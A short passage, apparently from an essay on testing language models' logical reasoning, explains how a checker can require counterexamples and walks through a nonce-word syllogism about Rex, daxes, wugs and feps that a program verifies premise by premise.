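A checker could ask for a counterexample instead, meaning a situation in which all the premises are true and the query is false. (With three labels, "unknown" also requires a second situation in which the query is true.) Take the version of the Rex problem without "Every dax is a wug":

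> Rex is a dax. Every wug is a fep. Query: Rex is a fep.

The model has to work backwards from "fep" and make Rex a dax that is neither a wug nor a fep. The shortcut of giving Rex every property except being a fep fails, because Rex would then be a wug and not a fep, which breaks the second premise. A program can verify the answer by checking each premise in turn, much as Selsam and colleagues checked the assignments they read out of NeuroSAT.
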